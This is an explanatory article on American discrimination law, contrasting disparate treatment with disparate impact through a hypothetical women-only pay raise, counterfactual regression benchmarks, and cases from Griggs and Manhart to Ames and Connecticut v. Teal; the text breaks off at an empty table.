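# Disparate treatment, disparate impact, and adjusting one group's pay or outcomes by counterfactual reasoning

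## Two legal meanings of discrimination, and the question of adjusted outcomes

American law uses the word "discrimination" for two wrongs. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a trait the law protects, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A firm that refuses to hire women commits disparate treatment. A firm that makes every applicant lift a heavy weight has no rule about women, but its test will exclude many of them. The test has an unlawful disparate impact unless the job requires that strength. British and European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

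The two prohibitions are usually compatible. They can conflict when someone closes a gap between groups by changing one group's results, based on an estimate of what its members would have had if they had belonged to the other group, or if nobody had discriminated.

Suppose a woman and a man do the same job for the same employer, have the same record, and each earn $54,000. The employer's statistical model of pay, built from the salaries of its male staff, predicts $60,000 for a man with that record. The employer reasons that the woman would earn $60,000 if she were a man, and raises her pay by $6,000. It leaves the man's pay at $54,000, although the model predicts $60,000 for him too.

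The man has an obvious complaint. He is exactly as far below the prediction as she was, and he missed the raise because of his sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, forbids an employer to discriminate in pay against "any individual" because of sex. His claim therefore does not obviously fail just because men as a group earn more.

The employer can reply by citing disparate impact. Suppose women on the staff earn less on average than men with similar records because of a neutral-looking practice, such as basing starting pay on a recruit's last salary. Women could sue over that practice even if nobody meant them harm. To avoid the suit, the employer has to compare pay by sex, and if it finds a gap, the quickest way to close it is to pay women more. Several American universities have given female faculty raises of roughly this kind, and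 men have sued over them.

### Which laws apply

Several statutes cover discrimination, each in a limited area, and they differ on whether a claimant can rely on disparate impact. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (July 2025), a summary for members of Congress.

| Law | What it covers | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
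| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Hiring, firing, pay and other terms of employment | Yes, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and by statute since 1991 |
| Equal Pay Act of 1963 | Unequal pay for men and women who do equal work | No separate claim, but the claimant need not prove motive |
| Fair Housing Act of 1968 | Selling, renting and financing homes | Yes; the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015 |
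| Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 | Loans and other credit | Courts and agencies had applied the theory as of July 2025 |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Programmes that take federal money, such as schools and hospitals | Not in private suits |
| Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment | Acts of government only | No; the claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose |

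Title VII is usually the first law to consider in a pay dispute. It binds unions, employment agencies, and private and public employers with at least fifteen staff, and it covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Under subsection (j), nothing in Title VII requires an employer to prefer a group merely because the employer has fewer of its members than the surrounding population or workforce would suggest, but this leaves open whether an employer may choose to do so. Under subsection (k), an employer that discriminates intentionally cannot plead business necessity, the defence that a practice with unequal effects serves the needs of the job.

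The Equal Pay Act is narrower and in some ways harsher on employers. A claimant must show substantially equal work, similar working conditions, and higher pay for the other sex; *Cost of Being a Female in the Workplace* (2022), a law review article, takes this list from a 2020 appeals court decision, *Rizo v. Yovino*. The employer can then avoid liability only by proving one of four exceptions, listed in the Department of Labor's *Equal Pay Act*: a seniority system, a merit system, a system that pays by quantity or quality of output, or "any other factor other than sex". The National Women's Law Center (2019), an advocacy group, complained that some courts read "any other factor" so broadly that it has become a loophole.

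The Act protects men on the same terms as women. After the raise, the man in the example can point to a woman who is paid $6,000 more for equal work, and the employer would have to show that its pay model falls within one of the four exceptions. The employer also cannot comply by cutting anyone's wages. *Equal Pay Act*, a guide from MTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for local governments, explains that if a woman is paid $600 and a man $700 for equal jobs, the employer may not reduce his pay to $600 to comply.

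Public employers such as state universities and city fire departments must comply with both Title VII and the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which does not bind private firms. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has held that unequal effects alone do not breach the Clause. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means of pursuing it. They apply a somewhat milder test to classifications by sex.

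Courts have not settled how a claimant can prove discriminatory purpose when a rule is neutral. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, Associated Press). A group of parents accuses the district of designing a race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. The case was originally dismissed because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group must show that such a policy harmed it disproportionately before it can prove intentional discrimination. They may therefore have to decide how much disparate impact a disparate-treatment claim requires.

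### Who can sue, and who must prove what

An individual can sue, a group can sue as a class, and a government agency can bring an enforcement action. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces Title VII. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 civil enforcement actions over algorithms, which include all three kinds. In one, rental applicants in Massachusetts sued a tenant-screening company. In another, the EEOC pursued a tutoring company whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

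A member of a majority group can sue on equal terms. Some federal appeals courts used to require extra evidence from such claimants, called "background circumstances", suggesting that the employer discriminated against the majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in June 2025, in a case about a heterosexual employee. The man on $54,000 therefore faces the same standard of proof as a woman would.

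The claimant must first make a prima facie case, the minimum showing that obliges the other side to answer. In *Ames* (reprinted in Rieders Travis' *Civil Rights*), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson repeated the usual requirements for hiring cases. The claimant must show that she applied for an available job, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination.

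The next step depends on the type of claim. In a disparate-treatment case, the employer must offer a legitimate reason for what it did, and the claimant must then show that this reason is a pretext for discrimination. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a woman sued a state agency that had hired her. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the Supreme Court that the agency had only to produce evidence of a reason, without having to persuade the court that the reason was real. The burden of persuading the court stayed with her throughout.

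This three-step routine, which lawyers call the *McDonnell Douglas* framework after a 1973 case, may not last. Amy Howe reported on SCOTUSblog that Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote in *Ames* that it has no basis in the statute and that he would be willing to consider overruling it. In any case, the framework is meant to uncover hidden motives. An employer that has announced a raise for women only has no hidden motive to uncover, so the dispute is over whether the law excuses the raise.

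Disparate-impact cases place a heavier burden on the employer. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the steps with a stockroom that hires only people who are at least six feet tall. The applicants identify the height rule and show that it excludes far more women than men. The employer must then justify the rule, perhaps by showing that workers have to reach the top shelves. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller group disparity, such as buying step stools. Under Title VII, the employer must prove its justification, not merely state it. The Supreme Court had ruled otherwise in 1989, and Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991. However, a disparate-impact finding under Title VII does not bring the damages that disparate treatment can.

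Federal agencies have meanwhile turned against the doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in an opinion to the EEOC, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers into race-based decisions, and that disparate-impact liability properly covers only practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind those decades-old guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

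Neither step repeals anything. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, pointed out that the June opinion leaves Title VII and the private right to sue unchanged. As of December 2026, an employer with a pay gap faces less risk of federal enforcement, but its employees can still sue.

### Counterfactuals and predicted pay

The employer justified the raise by claiming that she would be earning $60,000 if she were a man. Philosophers and statisticians call this a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some fact had been different. An everyday example is "if the road had been dry, the car would have stopped."

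Discrimination law also relies on counterfactuals. The Office of Legal Counsel, citing a 2007 Supreme Court decision, reads "because of" in Title VII as requiring a but-for cause, a factor without which the decision would have been different. To find one, a court has to imagine the same decision with the trait changed. Since 1991, Title VII has also had a looser test, which a claimant can meet by showing that the trait was one motivating factor among several. The man's complaint fits the but-for test, since he claims he would have had the raise if he were a woman with the same record.

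Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so employers and courts estimate it, and for pay the usual tool is regression. A regression is a formula that predicts one quantity from others, with numbers chosen to fit past data as closely as possible. (The standard method makes the sum of the squared errors as small as it can.) Suppose the employer fits one to its male staff and gets:

predicted salary = $40,000 + $1,500 × years of experience + $5,000 for a master's degree

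Someone with ten years' experience and a master's degree then has a predicted salary of $40,000 + $15,000 + $5,000 = $60,000. The formula has no term for sex, but sex enters through the choice of whose salaries are used to fit it.

A prediction of this kind is close to an average, and individual salaries fall above and below it. Suppose ten people have this same record. The five men earn $54,000, $58,000, $60,000, $62,000 and $66,000, an average of $60,000. The five women earn $50,000, $53,000, $54,000, $57,000 and $61,000, an average of $55,000. The women earn $5,000 less on average, which is evidence that something is wrong but not proof of discrimination, because the formula ignores performance, specialism and anything else the employer may legitimately pay for.

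The figures don't show how much the woman earning $54,000 has lost. Had she been a man, she might have been the man earning $66,000 or the one earning $54,000. It is also unclear whether $60,000 is the right benchmark for the group. If the employer had spent the same total on these ten people without regard to sex, the average would have been $57,500, and the men would be earning less than they do.

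So "what she would have earned" can mean more than one thing, and the choice of meaning affects every later question about the raise. Whether the raise is itself disparate treatment of the man depends on how courts define disparate treatment and which defenses they allow. Whether it cures or prevents disparate impact depends on what caused the women's lower pay, and on whether paying individuals more counts as correcting the practice behind it. Fairness is a separate question, because a court could uphold a raise that wrongs the man or strike down one that the woman deserves.

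## Disparate treatment: acting because of a protected trait

Whether the women-only raise breaks the law depends first on what counts as disparate treatment. The usual modern definition for Title VII comes from the Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), in which three employees said they had been fired for being gay or transgender. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that an employer breaks the law when it "intentionally treats a person worse because of sex". A claimant therefore has to show that the employer intentionally treated her worse than similar people, in hiring, firing, pay or some other term of the job, because of a protected trait. Lawyers call the person she compares herself with a comparator, who can be a real colleague or an imagined one.

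### The but-for test

"Because of" normally means but-for causation. Gorsuch described this test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, both mistakes may be but-for causes of the crash. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing to another reason for its decision if the decision would have been different without the protected trait.

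The result can depend on what a court holds fixed when it imagines changing the trait. Gorsuch imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are otherwise identical in the employer's view. The employer fires only the man. If his sex were different but he were still attracted to men, he would keep his job, so sex is a but-for cause.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, added two more employees to the example, a woman attracted to women and a man attracted to women. The employer fires the gay man and the lesbian and keeps the other two. If we hold fixed that the gay man is attracted to his own sex, then changing his sex makes him a lesbian, and he still loses his job. Gorsuch answered that an employer cannot apply such a rule without using sex. He imagined an office party at which a model employee introduces a wife, Susan. Whether that employee keeps the job depends on the employee's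 sex.

Gorsuch's reading won six votes and is the law, but it leaves some odd cases. Legal scholars have asked about an employer who objects only to bisexual people. If the employee's sex were different but the employee were still attracted to both sexes, the employer's decision wouldn't change.

The man on $54,000 has an easier case because nobody needs to argue over descriptions. Change his sex on the day of the raise, leave the rest alone, and he receives $6,000. A court does not have to imagine the career he would have had if he had been born a woman. (Some philosophers doubt that anyone can change a person's sex or race in thought and leave the rest of the person as it was.)

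An employer also cannot answer a man's claim by pointing to how men fare in general. Gorsuch imagined an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. That employer treats men and women about equally as groups, but each firing breaks the law.

### How claimants prove it

The evidence a claimant needs depends on how openly the employer acted. An explicit rule is the easiest case. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company allegedly refused to hire women with young children while hiring men with children of the same age. The rule itself showed discrimination, even though it applied only to women with young children and the company tended to favour women in its hiring overall.

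Even without a written rule, a claimant may have direct evidence, such as a remark by the person who made the decision. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse put off Ann Hopkins's promotion to partner, and a partner advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. However, other partners had complained about how she treated staff, a lawful reason to hesitate. Cases like hers, which mix lawful and unlawful reasons, led to a second test of causation.

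The two tests can lead to different results. Suppose promotion requires 70 points, and a manager takes five points off every woman's score. A woman who deserved 73 drops to 68 and misses the promotion because of her sex. Another who deserved 65 drops to 60, but she would have missed the promotion anyway, so her sex was not a but-for cause of that outcome, even though the manager lowered her score because of it.

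After the Supreme Court ruled on Hopkins's case in 1989, an employer in that position could escape liability altogether by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress changed this in 1991. Under subsection (m) of Title VII's main section, it is enough that the trait was "a motivating factor", even if the employer also had lawful reasons. The second woman can now win, but if the employer proves that it would have rejected her regardless, the court may only order it to stop discriminating and to pay her lawyers. It may not award her damages, back pay or the job. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court limited this looser test to discrimination based on the protected traits themselves, so employees who claim that an employer punished them for complaining about discrimination must prove but-for causation.

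Other statutes also keep the stricter test. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, bars race discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts. In *Comcast Corporation v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Black television entrepreneur Byron Allen sued Comcast over its dealings with his network. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he had to show, in Howe's summary, that Comcast would have made a different contracting decision but for race. If the manager in the example had docked points from Black candidates instead of women, the candidate who deserved 65 could win a limited order under Title VII but nothing under Section 1981. Claimants often sue under both statutes, so a jury may have to apply two tests to one decision. *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, a law review article, describes widespread confusion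 about causation among scholars, litigants, judges and juries.

Many claimants can't point to a discriminatory rule or remark, so they use the three *McDonnell Douglas* steps. The claimant makes a minimum showing, the employer gives a legitimate reason, and the claimant then proves that the reason is a pretext. In the original case, Percy Green, a Black mechanic, had joined a protest in which activists used their cars to block the roads to the company's plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it turned him down, citing the protest. The Supreme Court let him try to prove that this reason was a pretext, for instance by showing that the company had kept or rehired comparators, meaning white workers who had done something comparably serious.

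In the Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described the first step as "not onerous" and flexible. At the last step, a claimant can persuade the court either that a discriminatory reason was more likely or that the employer's explanation is not credible.

Some justices want to discard this routine, but it still applies as of December 2026. *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas* (Gurrieri, 2026) reported in January that the Court had declined a former medical school dean's request to reconsider it. On 19 October the Court declined another such request, from a career counsellor at a government contractor, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

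### Intent without ill will

An employer that deliberately uses sex to decide who gets what has the intent needed for disparate treatment, whatever it hoped to achieve and even if it felt no hostility. Gorsuch compared discrimination to arson, which a person commits by deliberately burning down a neighbour's house even if the only aim is a better view.

The leading example is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which the Supreme Court considered a pension fund for about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Men and women with the same age, seniority and salary received the same monthly pension. Because women on average lived a few years longer and so collected more payments, the Department required them to contribute 14.84% more. For every $100 that a man paid in, a comparable woman paid $114.84 and took home $14.84 less.

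Nobody disputed the averages, but Justice John Paul Stevens held that the charge was unlawful. He reasoned that a generalisation about a group may be true and still not justify penalising a member it does not fit. Many women die earlier than the average man, and those women took home less pay throughout their working lives and got nothing extra in return.

The Department's best argument was that equal contributions are unfair to men, because men as a class then partly pay for women's longer retirements. Stevens replied that insurance always involves subsidies of this kind, and that unmarried workers already subsidise the pensions of married ones. He also pointed out that life expectancy differs by race. A white baby born in the United States in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, yet he thought nobody could reasonably read Title VII as allowing an employer to vary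 take-home pay by race on that ground.

The Department also argued that longevity fell under the Equal Pay Act's exception for "any other factor other than sex", which applies to pay claims under Title VII too. Stevens found no evidence that it had considered anything except sex in calculating the 14.84%. The Department couldn't defend the difference by arguing that women cost more to employ either, because Title VII contains no such defence. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Supreme Court extended the rule to pension plans that took equal contributions and paid women less each month.

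The women in *Manhart* won their claim but did not get a refund. Stevens thought that fund managers could reasonably have believed the charge was lawful, and that sudden repayments might harm other members. He added that refunding everything the women paid above the men's rate might have overcompensated them. Without the discrimination, everyone would have paid a single rate somewhere between the two. If all 12,000 employees had earned the same salary, a single rate raising the same total would have been about $102.47 for every $100 the men paid. Each woman's loss would then be about $12.37, not $14.84. The earlier example of ten salaries involves the same choice of baseline, between the men's average of $60,000 and the $57,500 that a sex-blind employer would have paid.

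### Knowing about an effect and aiming at it

A neutral rule raises a different difficulty because the employer has not openly used the trait. The main authority is a constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts placed veterans who passed its civil service exams ahead of all other candidates, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, lost jobs to men with lower scores. The legislators must have known that the preference would disadvantage women, but the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court held that a discriminatory purpose requires a government to choose a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm. The preference also disadvantaged many male non-veterans, which suggested that it was not aimed at women.

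Courts have drawn much the same line under Title VII. If a firm closes an expensive city office knowing that most of the staff there are Black, but would have closed it with a mostly white staff too, it has not committed disparate treatment, although the workers may have a disparate-impact claim. A recruiter who rejects graduates of one school because nearly all of them are Black has committed disparate treatment. The recruiter chose the school as a proxy for race, meaning a neutral-looking input that carries information about it. The claimant will need evidence of that purpose, such as an email or an implausible excuse.

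An employer cannot defend itself by showing that the recruiter never learned any applicant's race. In *Bostock*, Gorsuch imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box has discriminated, even if it takes care never to find out which of the two any applicant is.

A neutral rule chosen to help a group is harder to classify. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel took the view that a neutral measure adopted to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against whichever group loses by it. That would stretch *Feeney*, because a school board that wants more Black and Latino pupils in a selective programme may regret the loss of places for others, and so act in spite of that loss rather than because of it. But if the number of places is fixed, the board cannot raise one group's share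 without lowering another's, and the parents of the pupils who lose places will see little difference between the two motives.

The Montgomery County admissions case, now before the Supreme Court, involves such a policy. Balingit reported that the share of Asian American pupils in the programmes fell after the district began considering poverty in pupils' schools. Pupils now enter a lottery if their test scores are high enough, and the required score is higher for those from affluent schools, which many Asian American pupils attend. Asian Americans still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied.

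PRRAC (2026), a civil rights group that supports such policies, pointed out that even if the justices decide that the parents need not show a loss to the group as a whole, a county could still win later if it had no discriminatory purpose. It also worries that the justices may say more than the question requires. The parents' position has some support in *Manhart*, where good results for women as a group did not excuse the charge on each woman. However, the Department's rule in that case explicitly used sex, while the county's rule does not mention race.

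### Majority claimants, and how much harm they must show

An employer that openly uses the trait to help a disadvantaged group still meets the definition of disparate treatment. If it has two equally good candidates and picks the woman because it employs few women, the man loses the job because of his sex. The Supreme Court excused some such preferences under voluntary affirmative action plans in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), but such a plan is a defence for treatment that would otherwise be unlawful.

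Majority and minority claimants have had the same protection in principle since *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), in which an employer dismissed two white workers accused of stealing cargo but kept a Black worker accused of the same theft. Some appeals courts still demanded extra proof from majority claimants until *Ames*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then her own post to a gay man. The appeals court accepted that she would ordinarily have had little trouble making an initial case, but rejected her claim because she had no statistics showing a pattern against heterosexual staff and no evidence that a gay person had made the decisions. The Supreme Court threw out the requirement for extra proof and sent the case back without deciding whether Ohio had discriminated against her.

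A claimant must also have suffered some harm. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police department moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow out of its intelligence division and gave her post to a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular weekday schedule and a take-home car. Lower courts had thought these losses too minor, but the Supreme Court held that the harm need not be significant as long as it affects an identifiable term or condition of the job.

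It remains unclear how small a harm can support a claim. On 9 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a formal performance improvement plan is enough when the worker loses neither job nor pay, according to Law360's *Justices Pass On Chance To Assess Muldrow's Effect On PIPs*.

### The women-only raise

The man on $54,000 would have little trouble proving disparate treatment. Title VII expressly covers pay, and he earns $6,000 less than a colleague with the same record. The employer openly based the raise on sex, so he would not need to prove a hidden motive. The employer wanted equality between the sexes, but so did the Department in Los Angeles. The employer's $60,000 figure may be an accurate average, but Stevens did not accept an accurate average as a reason for treating an individual according to group.

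The employer therefore needs a justification that the law recognises. One exception in the U.S. Code lets an employer hire by religion, sex or national origin, but never by race, where the trait is a genuine requirement of the job. It doesn't cover paying two people differently for the same job. The Equal Pay Act's exceptions don't fit either. Earning $6,000 less than predicted may be a factor other than sex, but both employees do, so it doesn't explain why only one received the money.

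The employer could have avoided the problem by offering the raise to everyone paid at least $5,000 less than predicted. Among the ten people in the earlier example, three women and one man would have received it. This rule does not use sex to decide who receives the raise, although men's salaries still set the benchmark. If the employer had chosen the cut-off to favour women, the question raised in Montgomery County might still arise.

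If the employer insists on a raise for women only, it can try to defend the raise as a voluntary plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*, or as a step to avoid disparate-impact liability. The second defense requires strong evidence under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The employer can also argue that the two employees were never in the same position, because she was paid $54,000 because of her sex and he was paid that amount for some other reason. The raise would then repay money the employer owed only her. This argument requires evidence about her own pay, which a $5,000 gap between the average woman and the average man does not provide.

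## Disparate impact: neutral practices with unequal effects

The women in the example may have a disparate-impact claim if their lower pay comes from the employer's use of past salaries. Suppose the employer offers every recruit 10% more than their last job paid. Men with ten years' experience and a master's degree come from jobs paying $50,000 on average, so they start on about $55,000. Women with the same experience and degree come from jobs paying $46,000 on average, so they start on about $50,600. The employer never considered sex, but the women start on about $4,400 less on average because of its rule.

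### Griggs and the diploma rule

The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Until 1965 the company openly kept Black workers in the Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments.

When the company dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for any move out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new recruits to pass two aptitude tests to join any department except Labor. A few months later it let existing staff without a diploma transfer if they passed tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of them would have failed.

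The company applied these rules to everyone, but the rules excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two tests. Chief Justice Warren Burger linked the gap to the inferior education that Black workers had received in segregated schools.

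The lower courts found that the company had not adopted the rules in order to discriminate, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The company was even paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But Burger held, with no dissent, that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to the job. The company had made no serious study of whether its rules did. A vice president testified only that the company expected the requirements to improve the workforce in general. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule were still doing the work well and being promoted.

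Burger also wrote that employers could still use tests and insist on real qualifications, and that nobody was entitled to a job merely because he belonged to a minority or had suffered discrimination. He said that preference for any group, "minority or majority", was exactly what Congress had banned. *Griggs* therefore gives the women a way to challenge the last-salary rule, but it does not authorise the employer to keep the rule and pay women extra.

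### Wards Cove and the Act of 1991

Eighteen years later, the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), which concerned salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs. The two groups had separate dormitories and mess halls. The cannery workers blamed the disparity in jobs on several practices, including nepotism, a preference for rehiring former staff, and separate hiring channels for the two kinds of job.

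They relied on a comparison between the two workforces. At one cannery, 52% of the line workers were nonwhite, compared with about 17% of new hires for medical jobs and 15% for office jobs. Justice Byron White, writing for five justices, rejected the comparison because many of the better jobs needed electricians, engineers or boat captains, and the proportion of nonwhite workers on the canning lines did not indicate how many qualified nonwhite candidates existed. He wanted a comparison with qualified people in the labour market or qualified applicants. Otherwise, he feared, any employer with an imbalance somewhere in its workforce would adopt quotas to stay out of court.

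Similarly, comparing the average pay of all women at the firm with that of all men would prove little if the men had more experience. This is why the pay example holds experience and education fixed.

White also required the workers to show which practice caused the disparity and to persuade the court that the employer's justification failed. The employer only had to offer evidence that a practice served its legitimate goals "in a significant way". Justice Harry Blackmun objected in dissent that proving the effect of each practice separately was impossible in a case like this.

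In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time and put the burden of proving the justification on the employer. The Act's stated purposes, reprinted in the online law textbook Open Casebook, include restoring the concept of "business necessity" from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*. But Congress kept Justice White's requirement in *Wards Cove* that claimants identify a particular practice, with one exception.

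### The three steps

Title VII now sets out the order of proof in subsection (k) of its main section. The claimant first has to show that "a particular employment practice", such as a test, a height rule, a pay formula or a piece of software, causes a disparate impact. If a firm hires through an exam, an interview and a background check and ends up with few women, that result alone doesn't show which of the three is responsible. The claimant can challenge the whole process as one practice if the elements of a decision are "not capable of separation for analysis". This may be the case when a manager weighs exam, interview and references together and keeps no record of how much each counted.

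A $5,000 gap in average pay doesn't identify a practice, so the women in the example would do better to add each person's last salary to the pay regression. If the gap then disappears, the last-salary rule probably explains it. In a disparate-treatment case, the employer could use this result as a defence, since it suggests that managers looked at past pay and not at sex. In a disparate-impact case, the result helps the women because it connects the gap to a rule they can challenge.

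Section 703(h) of Title VII protects genuine seniority, merit and output-based pay systems unless the employer intends to discriminate. The Equal Pay Act also makes exceptions for these systems. If women earned less because a genuine seniority system rewarded longer service, they could not win by showing its unequal effects alone.

Once the claimant has connected a practice to a disparity, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Those limits excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state argued that guards needed to be strong, but it produced no evidence linking height and weight to the strength the job required. The Supreme Court rejected the argument,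 noting that the state could test applicants' strength directly.

Employers usually defend a test by validating it, which means collecting evidence that it measures something the job needs. Federal guidelines recognise three kinds of validation study. A criterion-related study checks whether people with higher scores later perform better. A content study checks whether the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study checks whether the test measures a trait, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for the job.

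It remains unclear how necessary a practice has to be. Congress did not define "business necessity", and the decisions before *Wards Cove* don't agree on a formula. In *Griggs*, Burger asked for a "manifest relationship" to the job, yet White cited *Griggs* for his looser test in *Wards Cove*. In its June 2026 opinion on Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel would accept almost any rational business reason.

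If the employer proves its defence, the claimant can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The women might propose a scale that sets starting pay by experience and education. The employer might reply that it would lose good recruits who already earn more than the scale allows, and the court would have to weigh the evidence for this.

For this last step, Congress told courts to follow the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the decision in *Wards Cove*. That date excludes Justice White's statement in that case that an alternative must be as effective as the employer's own practice, with cost taken into account. But four justices had already written in 1988 that cost was relevant, so lawyers still argue about how much extra expense an employer has to accept.

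### How large a disparity counts

The usual measure of disparate impact in hiring and promotion appears in the EEOC's *§ 1607.4* (2024), part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares selection rates, the share of each group's candidates that the employer selects. The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of a disparate impact.

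Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer hires 60 men and 42 women. The ratio is 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70, so the practice fails the rule. To pass, the employer would have had to hire at least 48 women. Both requirements in *Griggs* fail by a wide margin. The ratio is 12 ÷ 34 = 0.35 for the diploma requirement, based on the census figures, and 6 ÷ 58 = 0.10 for the tests in the EEOC's case.

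The ratio takes no account of chance, so courts and statisticians also use significance tests. A common one starts by assuming that sex made no difference. In the example, the employer hired 102 of 200 applicants, or 51%. If both groups really had a 51% chance, the gap between their rates would still vary from one round of hiring to the next, with a standard error (its typical size) of

√(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

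The actual gap is 0.18, or about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. By convention, statisticians call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to about two standard errors.

The two measures can disagree, as these figures show.

| Applicants | Men hired | Women hired | Adverse impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
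|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men, 100 women | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 10 men, 10 women | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 5,000 | 4,800 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule on weak evidence. If it had drawn ten of the twenty names from a hat, one sex would have led by at least six to four about two-thirds of the time. The large employer passes the rule easily, but chance is an unlikely explanation for its gap. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference matters both statistically and in practice.

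Another weakness is that the ratio depends on which outcome the employer counts. If 98% of white candidates and 90% of Black candidates pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92. But the failure rates are 2% and 10%, so a Black candidate is five times as likely to be rejected at this stage.

Selection rates also don't work for pay, because everyone on the payroll receives a salary. The women in the example would have to compare salary amounts, usually with a regression, and test whether chance could explain the gap.

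### Correct totals and an unlawful test

An employer that finds a disparity may leave the practice alone and correct the totals at the end. Connecticut tried this in the case that became *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black state employees had received provisional promotions to supervisor and had done the job for nearly two years. To keep it, they had to pass a written exam, and all four failed. Of the 329 people who took the exam, 48 identified themselves as Black and 259 as white, according to Quimbee's summary of the case.

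According to the Supreme Court's opinion, 26 Black candidates (54%) and 206 white candidates (80%) passed. The adverse impact ratio was 0.68, and the gap was nearly four standard errors. The four sued. About a month before the trial, the state chose its permanent supervisors from those who had passed. It considered their past work, managers' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority, then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative action programme. It promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white ones.

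| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
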